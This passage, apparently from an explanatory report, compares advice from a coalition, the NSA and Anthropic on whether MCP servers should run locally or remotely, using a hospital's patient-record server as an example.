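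The last recommendation is sensible because GitHub already holds its customers' code, while an outside operator would be another company with access to it. The Coalition's advice isn't fully independent of the MCP project's, because an Anthropic employee was one of its three editors and the group worked with MCP's maintainers. The advice also dates from January 2026, so its discussion of sessions describes the older revisions.

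The NSA advises organisations to "always prefer a local instance" of an MCP server when they process private data. It doesn't say that "local" means stdio, and elsewhere it recommends that organisations maintain servers locally and make them available for internal use, which suggests that a shared server on the organisation's own network would also qualify. Anthropic advises companies to build remote servers if they want agents everywhere to reach their products, but it still recommends command-line tools for local work. A hospital could reasonably follow both sets of advice by keeping its patient-record server on its own network and using a supplier's remote server to order equipment.
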